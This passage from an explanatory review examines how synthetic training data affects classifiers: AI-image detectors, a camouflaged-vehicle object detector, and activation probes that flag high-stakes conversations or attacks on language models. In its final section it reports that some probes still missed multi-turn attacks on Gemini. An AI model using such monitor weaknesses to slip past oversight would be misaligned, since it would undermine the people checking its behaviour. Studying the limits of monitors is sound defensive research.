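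Checkervarty also cites a 2026 study by Kirch and colleagues, which found that the effect of the method for generating training data varied greatly between behaviours and was largest for those defined by the intention behind a reply rather than its wording. They concluded that closing a gap between domains may require much more varied training data. This fits the results for instruction but not those for high-stakes, where one kind of conversation covered most of what the others contributed.

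### Detectors trained on one family of image generators

When a classifier is trained to detect AI-generated images, the synthetic images are the class it has to find, not substitutes for real examples that were hard to collect. A new generator therefore changes what a positive example looks like, so the range of generators in the training data matters directly.

In *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026) trained detectors on several image collections and tested each detector on the other collections. The synthetic training pictures in CNNSpot all come from ProGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of generator. The fakes in SynthCLIC and SynthBuster+ come mostly from diffusion models, a newer type that starts with random noise and removes it step by step. SynthCLIC pairs photographs with fakes generated from descriptions of those photographs,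 so the two classes have similar content. CF-Eval covers 21 generators of various types.

Most of the detectors in the table are linear classifiers that use CLIP features. The last one, CommunityForensics-384, comes from other researchers, who trained it on images from 4,803 generative models. The scores are average precision for each generator, averaged across generators. A random classifier would score about 0.5 on SynthCLIC and SynthBuster+, which have as many fakes from each generator as real photographs.

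| Training data | SynthCLIC | SynthBuster+ | CNNSpot | CF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot (one GAN) | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| SynthCLIC (four recent generators) | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| SynthBuster+ (13 generators) | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| All three collections | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Pictures from 4,803 models | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The detector trained on ProGAN images did no better than guessing on the two collections of newer fakes. A conventional image network trained on the same data also scored near chance, at 0.49 and 0.52.

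In the other direction, the SynthCLIC detector did worse than guessing. It scored 0.42 on CNNSpot, and in a related analysis its AUROC was 0.094, so it usually ranked photographs as more likely to be fake than the GAN pictures. To look for an explanation, Willi and colleagues compared the detector's scores with descriptions of photographic qualities. Pictures with clean framing and high clarity tended to get higher fake scores, while those that resembled instant film or documentary photographs tended to get lower ones. Many GAN pictures in CNNSpot have low resolution and visible flaws, so a detector that has learned to associate polish with fakes would tend to mistake them for photographs. The evidence is only correlational, and no single quality had a correlation above about 0.33 with the score.

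The last row of the table suggests that training on a wide range of generators helps, but the detectors also differ in network design and amount of training data. CommunityForensics-384 trained on 2.7 million synthetic pictures and as many real ones, while the ProGAN detector trained on 1,000 of each. CommunityForensics-384 got its best score, 0.99, on a test set from the researchers who built it, and scored 0.87 on SynthCLIC.

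The row for all three collections is a somewhat fairer test of variety. Together they have roughly twice as many synthetic pictures as SynthBuster+, the largest of the three, and combining them raised the score on CF-Eval from 0.79 to 0.93. Willi and colleagues cite earlier work in which CLIP-based detectors gained little from more than about 10,000 pairs of pictures, so variety probably accounts for much of the rise. An experiment that kept the total number of pictures fixed while drawing them from 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 generators would settle the question.

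A varied training set still doesn't cover every kind of fake. In CF-Eval, the SynthCLIC detector scored 0.87 on other latent diffusion models, which most resemble its training data, 0.73 on commercial generators and 0.36 on GANs. Deepfake-Eval-2024 poses a related problem for detectors because people have also edited and shared its fakes.

### Adding edited photographs to real ones

Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, used synthetic images to prepare an object detector for a known shift, from uncamouflaged to camouflaged military vehicles. They had 360 training photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles in 15 classes, and used two image-editing models, Qwen and Flux, to add foliage, netting or special camouflage covers. The test set contained 303 real photographs of camouflaged vehicles.

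Their measure, mean average precision (mAP), runs from 0 to 100 and also takes account of how closely the detector's boxes fit the vehicles. The figures are averages over three training runs:

| Training data | Uncamouflaged | Camouflaged |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 86.6 | 56.8 |
| 25% with black bars drawn across the picture | 87.5 | 62.6 |
| 25% edited by Flux | 87.3 | 61.4 |
| 25% edited by Qwen | 87.7 | 69.9 |
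| 25% edited by Qwen after extra training | 86.1 | 67.5 |
| 50% edited by Qwen after extra training | 85.6 | 64.9 |

The original detector scored about 30 points lower on camouflaged vehicles. Training on pictures edited by Qwen recovered 13 of these points, and training on pictures with black bars recovered nearly six, so part of the benefit comes from training on partly hidden vehicles. Pictures edited by Flux helped no more than the black bars, and Stein and colleagues noticed that Flux often failed to produce the camouflage they had asked for.

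Stein and colleagues tried shares of synthetic data from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points, and 25% consistently gave the best results. In the last two rows, doubling the share lowered the score from 67.5 to 64.9, but each figure has a standard deviation of 2.6 over only three runs, so the difference could be due to chance. The higher share did help with one type, multi-spectral camouflage, which alters a vehicle's appearance to several types of sensor. The score there rose from 76.5 to 79.8, while on foliage it fell from 68.9 to 62.9.

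The comparison also doesn't show the effect of adding synthetic pictures, because the researchers kept the number of synthetic pictures fixed at 1,080 and changed their share by repeating the 360 real photographs more or less often. At a synthetic share of 25%, each real photograph appeared nine times for every pass through the synthetic pictures, and at 50% it appeared three times. The lower score may therefore come from less training on real photographs.

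The results for multi-spectral camouflage also suggest that poor synthetic examples can do harm. The detector trained only on real photographs scored 75.4 on this type. With pictures from Qwen, which could not reproduce the camouflage from a description, it scored 70.9. After Qwen was trained on 14 pairs of pictures with and without the camouflage, the detector scored 76.5. The differences are again uncertain, with standard deviations of up to 6.4 points.

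In their review, Hofmeijer and colleagues report that several object detection studies found variation more useful than realism for transfer from synthetic to real images. Qwen's advantage over black bars seems to contradict this, but the tasks differ. Stein and colleagues knew that the test vehicles would be camouflaged, so they could imitate that one change closely. A developer who doesn't know what will change has more reason to vary the lighting, textures and backgrounds widely, even if many of the images look unrealistic.

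### Artefacts, coverage or shared labels?

A classifier might lose accuracy on real data because the generator left artefacts in the training examples, or because those examples covered too few kinds of case. Using the same model to label both the training and test data tends to raise the score on real data, so it could hide part of a loss but is unlikely to cause one.

An artefact can act as a shortcut only if it is more common in one class than in the other. GPT-4o wrote both the high-stakes and the low-stakes texts for McKenzie and colleagues, so its general style could not reveal the label. However, some words could, because "crisis" was typical of the high-stakes texts, and "minor" and "whiskers" of the low-stakes ones. McKenzie and colleagues removed the texts that depended most on such words, but the probe still gave a false alarm for a harmless question about an emergency exit. In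 AI-image detection, by contrast, only the fakes have passed through a generator, so any trace it leaves predicts the label perfectly in training but may be missing from images made by a later generator.

Checkervarty's experiments allow a direct comparison of the effects of artefacts and coverage. Probes trained on real conversations of the same kind as the test data reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on every dataset, while probes trained on generated conversations of that kind reached 0.84 to 0.96. Narrow coverage of kinds can't explain this gap, because the kind matched the test data in both cases, and adding more examples did not close it. The generated conversations must have had something wrong or missing. When a language model was given real samples before writing the generator's prompts, AUROC rose by as much as 0.23 on some datasets. At least part of the gap therefore came from inaccurate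 content, which better prompts can correct, rather than from an unavoidable trace of machine writing.

One result suggests that extra synthetic data can make a probe rely more on patterns specific to its generator. With general instructions, instruction probes trained on conversations from Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.778 with 80 examples but only 0.712 with 590. Probes trained on data from the other three generators showed no such decline for this concept.

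The clearest evidence that coverage matters comes from the Gemini probes. Adding long inputs to the training data of one type of probe cut its misses on long attacks from 88% to about 1%. Coverage also explains most of why some of Checkervarty's concepts need more data than others. But the probes still missed multi-turn attacks on Gemini after training on that kind of attack. Artefacts in the synthetic training conversations may have contributed, or the attacks may be hard to recognise.

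Shared labels probably account for only a small part of the high-stakes result. In Checkervarty's study, four models other than GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, and the probes still reached a mean AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 on four of the same datasets with the same GPT-4o labels. McKenzie and colleagues report just over 0.95 for their best probe on the spare examples from those datasets. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies probed different language models and Checkervarty used real conversations with GPT-4o labels to decide when to stop training. It also can't detect errors that all these language models share. To find those errors, people would have to label a larger sample, including the borderline cases that were removed based on GPT-4o's ratings.

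The benefit of a few real examples doesn't identify the cause either. Hofmeijer and colleagues say it is an open question why small numbers of real pictures produce large gains. They suggest that real pictures may correct shortcuts learned from artefacts, and cite evidence that detectors trained on real pictures differ from those trained on synthetic ones mainly in their later layers, where a network combines simple features. But 32 real conversations also add new kinds of content and show how the test's labeller applies the concept. To separate these effects, a developer could add real examples only of kinds that the synthetic data already covers, and have people label both the additions and the test set.
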